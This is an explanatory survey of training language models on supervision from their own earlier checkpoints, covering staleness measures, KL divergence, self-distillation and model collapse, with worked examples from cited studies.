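# Training Models on Supervision from Their Own Earlier Checkpoints

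## What it means to train a model on its own earlier checkpoints

Developers often train a language model on output from an earlier version of the same model. Suppose a model solves some maths problems on Monday. Its developers train it on other problems until Friday, then train it on its solutions from Monday. Some of those solutions contain mistakes the model no longer makes, and some contain good methods it has since dropped. Training on them can therefore improve the model or make it worse, and it is not obvious in advance which.

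Developers train a model on its own earlier checkpoints partly because human-written solutions are expensive, and partly because some training methods need the model's own attempts, which take a long time to generate. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) includes this practice in its definition of self-improvement, which is a loop without continuous human supervision in which the outputs of earlier stages help supply the signal for later updates.

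A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in its training, so copies saved on Monday and Friday are two checkpoints. A policy is the model viewed as a rule for choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the prefix, which is the text so far. A rollout is a complete output sampled from the policy during training. Here, each rollout is one worked solution, including its final answer.

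A trainer can use Monday's solutions in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer treats a solution as correct text and raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it, whether the step is good or bad. In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, a program compares each attempt's final answer with a known one and gives a reward, such as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The trainer subtracts the average reward of several attempts at the same problem, then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the predictions of a teacher model. Monday's checkpoint can be the teacher and Friday's the student.

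### What the older version supplies

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) sorts supervisors by whether they provide an answer, a judgement of an answer, or a probability distribution over next tokens. Here we also split answers into full texts and bare labels, which gives four forms of supervision.

The simplest form of supervision is sampled text, as when Monday's whole solution becomes the target for fine-tuning. A hard label is a single answer or class. If Monday's model attempts an unsolved problem 64 times and most often arrives at 12, the trainer can treat 12 as the correct answer. A model-produced label used this way is called a pseudo-label. Token probabilities give more detail. After the words "So there are", Monday's model might give "12" a probability of 0.5, "14" 0.3 and "7" 0.2, and the student learns to match all three numbers.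 Monday's model can also provide a score or preference by grading a new solution 7 out of 10 or picking the better of two. Preference training can also use an older model only as a source of text. In SPIN, which Song and Zheng describe, the trainer repeatedly contrasts the previous model's responses with fixed demonstrations and teaches the new model to favour the demonstrations.

### Who wrote the text and who judged it

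The text and the label in a training example of this kind can come from model versions of different ages. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the model that wrote the text the behaviour policy. The labeller is the version that supplied the answer, score, preference or probabilities. Papers tend to use "stale" when either version is old. It is clearer to use "rollout staleness" when the model being trained has changed since the behaviour policy's version, and "label staleness" when it has changed since the labeller's.

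Solutions and their grades can easily come from different checkpoints. If Friday's model regrades Monday's solutions, the grades are new but the text still follows Monday's lines of reasoning. Song and Zheng write that "Refreshing a score does not refresh a state," where a state is the prompt plus the prefix. If Monday's model grades Friday's solutions, the text is current, but the grader is at a disadvantage because it has to judge steps it might never have taken itself. Song and Zheng cite work on mathematical reasoning in which a fixed teacher continued a student's solution less and less accurately as the student-written part grew longer. If Monday's model both wrote and graded the solutions, its grading errors may well coincide with its solving errors. Labels from an answer checker don't go out of date, because the correct answer to a problem stays the same as the model changes.

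The field's terms mostly describe where the training text came from. Training is on-policy when the current model wrote the text, and off-policy when anything else did, including an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Offline means that the trainer works from a fixed collection. None of these terms specifies the source of the supervision. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) separates the two in a table of methods, with one column for the source of the text and another for the source of the supervision. On-policy and off-policy distillation differ mainly in where the text comes from, while self-distillation differs from both in where the supervision comes from.

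The table below applies the same test to the main families of methods. In iterated distillation, a student trained on a teacher's outputs becomes the next teacher, and the cycle repeats. In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and a teacher scores each token. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, some machines keep generating rollouts while others update the weights, so the weights have changed by the time the rollouts are used for training. Replay means deliberately storing past material and training on it again.

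| Method | Who writes the text | Who labels it | When writer and labeller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | People or the outside world supply the inputs; the model adds only the labels | The model as it stood at the start of the round | Inputs stay the same; the labeller changes every round |
| Iterated distillation | The previous generation's model, or people who supply fixed inputs | The previous generation's model | Once per generation, together if the model does both jobs |
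| On-policy distillation | The current student, or a slightly older copy of it | A teacher: another model, or an old checkpoint of the student | The writer every update or every few; the teacher often never |
| Asynchronous reinforcement learning | A copy of the policy that is some updates old | An answer checker or a reward model | The writer whenever the generating machines load new weights; a checker never |
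| Replay | Whichever checkpoint was current when the item went into storage | Whatever judged the item then | For a stored item, the writer never; the labeller only if someone scores it again |

Some real systems don't fit neatly into one of these rows. Some update the labeller slightly at every step by setting its weights to a running average of the student's recent weights. Others involve several student versions in a single example. *AsyncOPD* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2026) describes a distillation pipeline in which an old version of the student writes the text, a teacher scores it later, and the update comes later still. The text, the scored tokens and the model being updated may therefore belong to different student versions.

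Self-training is the oldest of these methods. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a signal detector that used "its own output instead of a teacher", and found that it never converges to the ideal detector but performs almost as well in practical cases. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, used two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing", to label about 2% of 7,538 uses of the word "plant". A classifier then labelled the rest over repeated rounds, with any label withdrawn if its probability fell below a threshold. Over twelve words, the method averaged 96.5% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for training on hand labels, though it also used a rule about whole documents that the hand-labelled version lacked.

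The modern loop is much the same. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that learns from a small labelled set and then assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled examples on which it is most confident. A new classifier is then trained on both the labelled and pseudo-labelled examples. Amini and colleagues point out that the selection matters because, if the first classifier labelled everything at once, the new one would perform no better.

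### Counting updates

The simplest measure of staleness is the number of updates between writing a token and training on it. If version $v$ of the model wrote the token and the trainer uses it at version $j$, the lag is $j - v$ updates. A long rollout can span several versions because the generating machines may load new weights partway through. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) therefore average the lag over all tokens of a rollout and split it into the part that builds up while the model writes the rollout and the part that builds up while the finished rollout waits in a queue.

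In practice the counts range from a few updates to a few dozen. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), on training software agents, reports a mean lag of 3.1 updates under a cap of four. The mean fell to 2.0 under the same cap after a change in how the system assigned work to its servers, so a configured limit is a poor guide to a run's actual staleness. *RLAX* (2025), a system for large-scale reinforcement learning, capped rollout staleness at 32 in its main run.

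The number of updates doesn't show how large they were. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) demonstrates this with Llama models and GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Among the runs that broke down, those with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ did so after 32 updates and those with a rate of 10⁻⁷ after 320, so the learning rate times the number of updates was the same. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Streaming On-Policy Distillation*, accordingly treat version lag as evidence of how far the model's distribution has shifted, not as a measurement of the shift. They also note that with a fixed teacher and a recorded prefix, updating the student doesn't change the teacher's target. It changes the student's own prediction at that point and the probability that the student will generate the same prefix again.

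### Measuring the change itself

A small example shows how far a count can mislead. Return to the prefix "So there are", and pretend that only three next tokens exist. Starting from Monday's checkpoint, two training runs each make ten updates. Run A uses a low learning rate and run B a high one. (The numbers are invented.)

| Next token | Monday's checkpoint | Run A, ten updates later | Run B, ten updates later |
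|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| "14" | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| "7" | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The usual measure of the gap between two such columns is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the distributions agree and grows as they separate, and it depends on which of them does the weighting. Write $q$ for the teacher, here Monday's checkpoint, and $p$ for the current model. The two directions are

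$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $a$. For run B the forward divergence is

$$0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}+0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.09}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.01}=-0.294+0.361+0.599=0.666$$

and the reverse divergence is

$$0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5}+0.09\ln\tfrac{0.09}{0.3}+0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.2}=0.529-0.108-0.030=0.391.$$

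For run A, both measures are about 0.0055. Both runs are ten updates from Monday's checkpoint, but run B has moved about 120 times as far as run A by the forward measure.

Most of run B's forward divergence comes from the token "7", which Monday's model still gave substantial probability and run B now gives almost none. The same token adds little to the reverse divergence, because the current model almost never picks it. The two divergences therefore have different effects as training targets. Forward KL heavily penalises a student for dropping anything the teacher rated likely. Reverse KL penalises it for choosing what the teacher rated unlikely, but can let it drop some of the teacher's options. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher distribution that has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Forward KL stretches the student over both peaks, and reverse KL settles it near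 one of them.

The direction of the divergence also seems to affect how well distillation works with old rollouts. Kang and colleagues distilled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 4-billion-parameter one and varied the staleness of the student's text. Reverse KL gave better accuracy on competition maths with fresh text, but its accuracy fell faster as the text aged, until forward KL overtook it. They attribute this to the system storing the teacher's scores for only a few tokens, because storing them for every possible token is impractical. Forward KL weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, whereas reverse KL needs scores for the tokens that the current student rates as likely, which may be missing from an old store. The two setups also differed in other ways, so the result is stronger evidence about those particular recipes than about the direction of the divergence.

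### The importance ratio

A third measure, the importance ratio, applies to individual outputs. It is the probability that the current model gives an output divided by the probability that the behaviour policy gave it. For our three tokens it is 1.10, 0.93 and 0.85 in run A, and 1.80, 0.30 and 0.05 in run B. Reinforcement-learning methods weight old samples by this ratio so that they can be used in place of fresh samples from the current model. The ratio for a whole rollout is the product of its token ratios, so small differences compound. Fifty tokens at 1.10 each give a ratio of about 117.

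When a few samples carry most of the weight, a large batch holds little information. The effective sample size is the number of fresh samples the weighted batch is worth. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that $n$ old samples are worth at most $n\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ fresh ones, where the KL divergence is that of the current policy from the policy that generated the samples. Run B's KL of 0.391 means that 100 old samples of that one token are worth at most 68 fresh ones. KL adds up across the tokens of a text, so if ten successive tokens had each shifted this much, 100 old samples would be worth at most 2 fresh ones. The same calculation for run A gives 95. The paper then approximates the KL by a constant times the number of gradient steps since the samples were collected. The constant depends on the learning rate and the typical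 size of the gradients, and run B would need one about seventy times as large as run A's.

Two cautions apply to measured ratios. Many systems generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effects by asking the training software for a third number, the token's probability under the old weights. The logarithm of the ratio then splits exactly:

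$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{q_{\text{sampler}}}=\underbrace{\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q_{\text{sampler}}}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

In their runs, the numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant, while the policy lag grew as updates accumulated. Only the policy lag counts as staleness here.

The other caution is that ratios on old rollouts compare the two versions on text that the old version wrote, so they can miss new behaviors that appear only in text the current model writes. Li, Zhou and Lan found collapses that a KL measured on the old sampler's prefixes failed to detect.

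### Drift and collapse

Behavioural drift is change in what a model does on fixed inputs as training proceeds, intended or not. It is a relation between two checkpoints, whatever they trained on, whereas staleness is a relation between a training example and the model about to learn from it. Drift can be measured by giving both checkpoints the same prefixes and computing the KL divergence between their predictions. The raw divergence is hard to interpret because two runs of the same recipe never produce quite the same model. Li, Zhou and Lan, who compared models trained with different corrections, solved this by dividing each divergence by the typical divergence between two independent runs of ordinary on-policy training. The same divisor would also work for drift between checkpoints.

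"Collapse" has at least three meanings in this literature. Model collapse is the loss of rare content and variety when generations of models train on their predecessors' outputs. Majority-vote collapse happens when a model is rewarded for matching its own most common answer, and its answers to each problem become more consistent but less accurate. In the extreme, according to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the model gives the same answer to every problem. Training collapse is a sudden, severe fall in reward during reinforcement learning.

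The distinction matters in practice because a falling reward is a warning sign of training collapse, whereas the reward rises in majority-vote collapse. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the AIME 2025 competition problems, where its majority answers were nearly always wrong from the start. The share of attempts that agreed with the majority climbed towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

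## Repeated training on a model's own outputs with nothing added

The simplest way to train a model on its earlier checkpoints is a closed loop. A checkpoint produces text or labels, the next version trains on them, and the cycle repeats with no answer checker, no new human data and no extra context for the labeller. There is a tidy argument that such a loop can't improve anything:

1. A model's outputs depend only on its weights, the prompt and some random numbers.
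2. The prompt and the random numbers hold no information about the right answers.
3. The outputs therefore hold no information about the right answers that the weights lacked.
4. A new model trained only on those outputs can't hold more of that information than the old one did.
5. A model that holds no more information can't perform better.

The first four steps are close to the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing a signal can't add information about its source. The conclusion in step 5 doesn't follow, because performance also depends on how well a model uses the information it has. Suppose a scientist draws a jagged curve through each of twenty noisy measurements. Smoothing the curve adds no measurements and discards some detail, but if the true relationship is smooth, the new curve will predict the next measurement better. The improvement comes from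 assuming smoothness. Every training procedure also favours some solutions over others, so refitting a model to its own predictions discards part of what it learned, which helps when that part is mostly noise.

Even without answers, prompts give the model some information, because they show which inputs occur in the world.

### How refitting removes noise

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, worked out this trade-off exactly for linear regression. Each example has $p$ numerical features, and its label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. There are fewer examples ($n$) than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The fitting procedure picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

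The first model trains on real, noisy labels. In every later round, the trainer draws $n$ fresh inputs, labels them with the current model's predictions without adding noise, and fits a new model to those labels alone.

Each refit projects the old weights onto the directions spanned by the new inputs. The $n$ inputs span only $n$ of the $p$ directions in the space of weights. The new model matches the old one along those directions, and its weights are zero along the rest because the procedure picks the smallest weights that fit. If $p$ is twice $n$, each refit removes the part of the weights along half of the directions, chosen more or less at random. Noise in the old weights points in no particular direction, so each round removes about half of its squared size. If $n$ were at least as large as $p$, the inputs would span the whole space and the refit would return the old weights.

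The true signal survives better if the inputs vary strongly along its direction, because some combination of the $n$ inputs will then point almost exactly that way. Wu and colleagues capture this with a model in which inputs vary $s$ times as much along one direction as along any other, and the true weights lie along it. Write $r^2$ for the squared length of the true weights, $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the label noise, $\tau$ for $p/n-1$ and $k$ for $s/(s+\tau)$, which is the fraction of the signal that each fit keeps. The risk, which is the expected squared error on a new input, is the sum of a systematic error $B_t$ and a stochastic error $V_t$ after round $t$:

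$$R_t=B_t+V_t,\qquad B_t=r^2s\left(1-k^{t+1}\right)^2$$

$$V_t=\frac{V_{t-1}}{1+\tau}+\frac{\tau r^2}{s}\,k^{2t+2},\qquad V_0=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau}+\frac{\tau r^2}{s}\,k^2$$

The systematic error measures signal forgetting. The missing share of the signal grows every round because $k$ is below 1. The stochastic error mostly measures noise, which shrinks by a factor of $1+\tau$ per round. It has an extra term because each projection is random and introduces a small error.

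With $\tau=1$, $s=25$, $r^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the stochastic error of 1.037 halves to 0.518 in round 1, and the new projection adds 0.034. The model keeps $(25/26)^2$, or 92.5%, of the signal. Squaring the missing 7.5% and multiplying by 25 gives a systematic error of 0.142. Further rounds go as follows.

| Round | Systematic error | Stochastic error | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 1.037 | 1.074 |
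| 1 | 0.142 | 0.553 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.616 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.183 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 0.793 | 0.119 | 0.911 |
| 5 | 1.099 | 0.084 | 1.183 |

Two rounds of refitting cut the error by 43% without any new answers, but by round 5 the model is worse than the initial model. With unlimited rounds, the error would rise to 25, the same as that of a model that predicts zero for every input.

The benefit depends on the signal lying where the inputs vary most. If they vary equally in every direction ($s=1$), signal and noise shrink at the same rate and the U-shaped curve disappears. With $\tau=1$, refitting then helps only when $r^2 < 2\sigma^2$, which is exactly when the first model does worse than predicting zero everywhere, so refitting only shrinks a bad model towards zero. When there are several signal directions of different strengths, the weak ones fade first because the projection treats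 them much like noise.

Wu and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They corrupted 40% of the labels for the first 10,000 images, then trained a new network from scratch in each round on fresh images labelled by its predecessor. Test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% by round 2 and then rose to 45.0%. The rise is small, but its timing fits the theory. With 80% of the labels corrupted, error kept falling through all four rounds, as expected if there was more noise to remove.

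For the linear case, Wu and colleagues give a formula that can help a developer decide when to stop. It estimates the risk after each round from the original noisy examples and the projections used so far. It needs no separate test set, but a developer can't use it without the original labels.

### Matching probabilities on existing text

Furlanello and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to match the outputs of teachers with the same architecture, and found that these "born-again networks" could outperform their teachers. Mobahi and colleagues (2020) analysed repeated self-distillation mathematically. According to the summary of their work in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), each round acts as extra regularisation, a pressure towards simpler solutions. This reduces overfitting at first, then causes underfitting, and eventually shrinks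 the predictions to zero.

If that is right, self-distillation should help language models most when they overfit, as happens when a developer trains many times on a small amount of text. *Self-Distillation for Data-Scarce Language Model Pretraining* (ICML 2026) tested this at eight levels of data scarcity and two model sizes. Self-distillation beat direct training whenever there was less text than the Chinchilla rule prescribes for a model of that size. It also beat two standard remedies for overfitting, weight decay and averaging the weights over training. The paper recommends using larger models, which overfit more readily but learn more from each token, and not sharpening or flattening the teacher's probabilities.

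Training on sampled text is riskier. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared a 300-million-parameter teacher with two students of the same size. The teacher's validation loss, its average prediction error per token of unseen text, was 3.71 (lower is better). The two students trained on the same number of tokens. One, trained only on text sampled from the teacher, reached 4.07. The other, trained half on the original corpus, repeated 16 times, and half on text from the teacher, reached 3.44. In this experiment, text sampled from a teacher of the same size was useful only when mixed with real text.

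### Training on raw samples

The strongest evidence that a model can improve by training on its own outputs alone comes from programming. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 programming problems. They dropped empty answers and one-line stubs, then fine-tuned the model on the rest without running or checking them. The share of LiveCodeBench v6 problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved on the first attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. All six models they tried improved, by between 2.1 and 12.9 percentage points.

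The way they sampled is what made this work. A sampler's temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether, for instance all but the ten most likely. At each position, let $S$ be the set of tokens that survive truncation and $q$ the distribution the sampler draws from. Zhang and colleagues show that fine-tuning on such samples minimises

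$$-\ln p(S)\;+\;(1-T)\,H\;+\;T\cdot\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_T)\;+\;\text{constant}$$

where $p(S)$ is the probability the new model gives to the surviving tokens, $H$ is a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability among them, and $p_T$ is the new model's distribution over $S$ at temperature $T$.

If the sampler uses a temperature of 1 and no truncation, $p(S)$ is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The second term is also zero, and the KL divergence starts at zero because the new model is initially identical to the old one. The model can therefore learn only sampling noise from ordinary samples, and the pessimistic argument is nearly right for this kind of training.

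With truncation, the first term moves probability away from the discarded tokens. With a temperature above 1, the second term spreads probability more evenly over the remaining tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that both changes suit code. After "if n ==", only one or two continuations make sense, and truncation removes the many unlikely tokens that would be mistakes. At the start of a function, several approaches may work, such as a loop or a recursive call, and flattening keeps all of them likely enough to be sampled. No single temperature suits both positions, which would explain why adjusting the original model's temperature without training only varied its score between 41.3% and 43.5%.

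They also tried to make the method fail by sampling at a temperature of 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish. Training on them still raised the score to 48.1%, as long as the sampler truncated unlikely tokens at test time. So correct solutions can't be the main source of the gain. The useful addition is the developers' rule of thumb that very unlikely tokens are usually mistakes.

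Zhang and colleagues searched over temperatures on the same benchmark, which may have inflated the main reported gain, though the model also gained 8.5 points on an earlier set of problems. The method uses only one round of training, so the result doesn't show that more rounds would help.

### Repeating it with ordinary text

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, ran three rounds of self-training. They noticed that studies reporting self-improvement tended to use strong models and carefully designed prompts, whereas studies reporting collapse used tiny models and unprompted text. So they combined capable models with a simple procedure. In each round, an OLMo-2 model with 7 or 13 billion parameters generated a billion tokens and then continued its pre-training on them. It generated each text either without a prompt or from the first 3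 or 64 tokens of a passage in its original training corpus.

Neither model had improved after three rounds. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the length of the prompt, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 11.0 to about 12 for the smaller model and from 9.6 to just over 10 for the larger, although the larger model's perplexity dipped to 9.3 after its first round of unprompted text before rising.

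To check whether the training settings were to blame, Nakamura and colleagues trained the models on a billion tokens from an existing corpus instead. The smaller model's average score rose to 60.6. The larger model's stayed at 65.3, whereas one round of training on its own text had lowered it to 64.5. Selecting samples by perplexity didn't help. The diversity of the generated text didn't track the scores, but its quality did get worse. When GPT-4o compared passages as training material, it chose the original corpus over the smaller model's unprompted text 86% of the time after round 1 and 98% after round 3.

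Nakamura and colleagues conclude that self-improvement depends on outside intelligence that people build into the procedure, such as well-chosen prompts or filtering by a checker. The coding result fits that conclusion if a truncation rule counts as outside intelligence. The results also depend on what each study measured. A model that stops producing unlikely tokens may write better programs but predict human text worse, because people sometimes write unlikely words. The losses were gradual, at one or two points over three rounds, and it would take more rounds to see where they end.

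### How rare content disappears

Model collapse, the loss of rare content over generations, can happen even if every model learns its training data perfectly.

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 short stories, exactly one is about a lighthouse. A model learns the share of each topic exactly and writes 1,000 new stories, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of the new stories is about a lighthouse is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model gives the topic a probability of zero, so it never reappears. A topic with ten stories in the original collection has only about a 0.004% chance of disappearing in the same round.

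Averaging over many repetitions of the experiment hides this. The mean number of lighthouse stories stays at one because runs in which the number doubles or triples balance the runs that lose the topic. A developer has only one run, and for this reason *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse should be defined by the probability that a single chain of models ends up far from the truth, not by an average over chains.

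If the process continues, one topic eventually takes over the whole collection. According to Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, each topic's chance of being the survivor in a loop without real data equals its original share. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the number of samples per generation times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original distribution. They estimate that with a quadrillion tokens of text, trillions of models could be trained before anyone noticed total collapse beginning. Rare content can disappear much sooner, because something that appears once in the data has a 37% chance of being lost in the first round, however large the data set is.

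Real models don't learn proportions perfectly, which adds to the damage. Shumailov and colleagues, whose 2024 paper in *Nature* made model collapse widely known, distinguish three sources of error. The first is sampling error, as in the lighthouse example. The second is that a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the third is that training may fail to find the best version the model could represent. A bigger model should reduce some of these errors, but *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models and data sets made collapse worse.

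Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect by fine-tuning OPT-125M, a small language model, first on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of that work, perplexity rose, fell a little and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, rather than growing without limit. Later generations also produced text that the original model would never have produced, which Shumailov and colleagues took as a sign that errors were passing from one generation to the next.

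### Replacing old data or keeping it

In the lighthouse example, each generation discards the stories it trained on. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked what happens if the trainer keeps them and adds the new ones. Their theory again uses linear regression, but unlike in Wu and colleagues' setting, there are more examples than features and every round adds fresh random noise to the labels.

Let $w_n$ be the weights of the $n$th model. Each round, the latest model labels the same inputs again and noise is added. Fitting those labels alone would return the latest model's weights plus a random error $e_n$. If the new labels replace the old ones, then

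$$w_n=w_{n-1}+e_n.$$

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up, and the $n$th model's error is $n$ times the first model's. If the labels accumulate, the fit to all $n$ sets is the average of the $n$ separate fits. The average of the first $n-1$ of them is $w_{n-1}$, and the newest is $w_{n-1}+e_n$, so

$$w_n=w_{n-1}+\frac{e_n}{n}.$$

Dividing an error by $n$ divides its square by $n^2$. Writing $E_1$ for the first model's error, the totals are

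$$E_n^{\text{replace}}=E_1\,n,\qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}}=E_1\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1\approx1.64\,E_1.$$

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first model's if the data are replaced and 1.55 times if they accumulate. The larger dataset explains only part of the difference. If each generation discards the old data but samples enough new data to match the size of the accumulated dataset, the error after ten generations is 2.93 times the first model's, and it keeps rising without limit.

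This result depends on the fresh noise. Without it, every $e_n$ would be zero and the model would never change, because refitting loses nothing when there are more examples than features. The noisy case resembles sampling text from a language model, which also involves chance, while the noiseless case that Wu and colleagues studied is closer to matching a teacher's full probabilities. This may partly explain why self-distillation on token probabilities has a better record than training on sampled text.

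Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the idea by training small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even the "real" data were therefore synthetic. A 9-million-parameter GPT-2 had a test loss of 1.82 in the first generation. When each generation's stories replaced the last, the loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. When the stories accumulated instead, the loss was 1.74 in the fourth generation. A replacement run with as much data as the accumulation run reached 2.18. With replacement, sampling at a temperature of 0.3, which favours likely words, raised the loss to 9.85 by the tenth generation.

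The later models also trained for longer, so the drop from 1.82 to 1.74 may not be due to the synthetic stories. Another of their experiments, on a fifth of the data, roughly compares adding synthetic stories with repeating the original ones. One pass over four generations of accumulated stories gave a loss of 2.28, while three passes over the original stories alone gave a lower loss of 1.99.

Accumulation doesn't fully protect rare content either. In a similar experiment with generated faces, error still rose slowly when the images accumulated. The faces remained broadly varied, but glasses and accessories stopped appearing.

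In all of these cases, the outcome depends on whether the chain of training leads back to something fixed. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's outputs, and finds that a model collapses if there is a path to it from models that receive nothing from a stable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its teacher learns only from stable sources. By this test, training every new student on one frozen checkpoint should be much safer than making each student the next teacher.

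### The dispute over whether accumulation is enough

Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argue in *Strong model collapse* that mixing in real data generally fails to prevent collapse unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the bound of 1.64 because the two papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed if its error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues compare its error with what real data would have achieved. Accumulating data keeps the error bounded, but adding synthetic data doesn't reduce it as new real data would. In the linear example, ten times as much real data would cut the error to about a tenth of $E_1$, whereas ten accumulated generations leave it at 1.55 times $E_1$.

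Schaeffer and colleagues found that much of the wider disagreement about model collapse comes from differing definitions. They counted eight in 28 papers. Three concern the average error: any increase, a catastrophic increase, or growth without limit. Four concern variety, lost rare content, blurred categories and invented content, and one concerns how quickly more data improves a model. Two groups looked at the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, and one called this collapse while the other called it evidence that collapse had been avoided.

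Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that models trained on the web won't suffer runaway error, because real data stay available, but that some rare content will disappear. Schaeffer is also an author of the accumulation study, so this isn't an independent assessment of it. The forecast also concerns models pre-trained from scratch on the web, where nobody deletes the old pages. A developer who trains a model on its own checkpoints decides which data to keep, and could easily replace all of it with the model's outputs.

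Some results that Schaeffer and colleagues set aside as unrealistic for web-scale pre-training are also more relevant to checkpoints. They criticise a 2023 analysis by Bertrand and colleagues for assuming that each model starts from its predecessor's weights, which they say no frontier developer does in pre-training. Continued training on outputs from earlier checkpoints does start from those weights. Bertrand and colleagues found that training repeated in this way stays stable if the first model is good enough and enough of the data remain real.

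### When a model can't tell its own text from real text

All these analyses measure how large an error becomes. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) instead ask whether a learner can still succeed at all if its own outputs leak into its training data. They use "replay" to mean this leak, not the deliberate storage of old data.

Their setting is a game in which an adversary secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection. The adversary then reveals valid strings one at a time, and after each one the generator produces a string of its own. The generator wins if, from some point on, every string it produces is valid and new. With replay, the adversary may also show the generator's own earlier outputs, including invalid ones, without saying where they came from.

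A generator that defends itself by ignoring every string it has produced before can discard real evidence, because the adversary can wait until the generator produces a valid string and only then reveal it as a genuine example. Whether there is a better defence depends on how much the generator has to achieve.

| What the generator has to achieve | Does replay make it harder? |
|---|---|
| Succeed after a fixed number of distinct examples, whatever the language | No, and it needs no more examples than before |
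| Succeed after a number of examples that may depend on the language | Yes, for some countably infinite collections of languages |
| Succeed eventually, with no limit set in advance | Not for countable collections, but yes for some larger ones |
| Eventually name a language from the collection whose strings are all valid | Yes, even for some finite collections |

In the first case, the defence is to restrict the generator's early outputs so that they can't crowd out the evidence. The last case is the closest to releasing a whole model, because the adversary may replay any string in the named language, not just those the generator has produced. These are worst-case results about an adversary with unlimited time, and they concern only validity and novelty, so a generator can win the game while producing a narrow range of strings. They do give a reason to label machine-written text at the source,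 because a generator that could distinguish its own leaked outputs from genuine examples would be back in the original game.

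## How search, checking and extra context improve self-generated labels

A model can learn from its own labels if they come from a stronger procedure than answering once in the ordinary way. Similarly, a chess player with an hour to think usually finds a better move than the one that looked best at first, and may then spot the same idea at once in later games. To get better labels, a developer can let the model search through many continuations before it settles on one, discard outputs that fail a check, or show the labeller something the student won't see, such as a worked solution.

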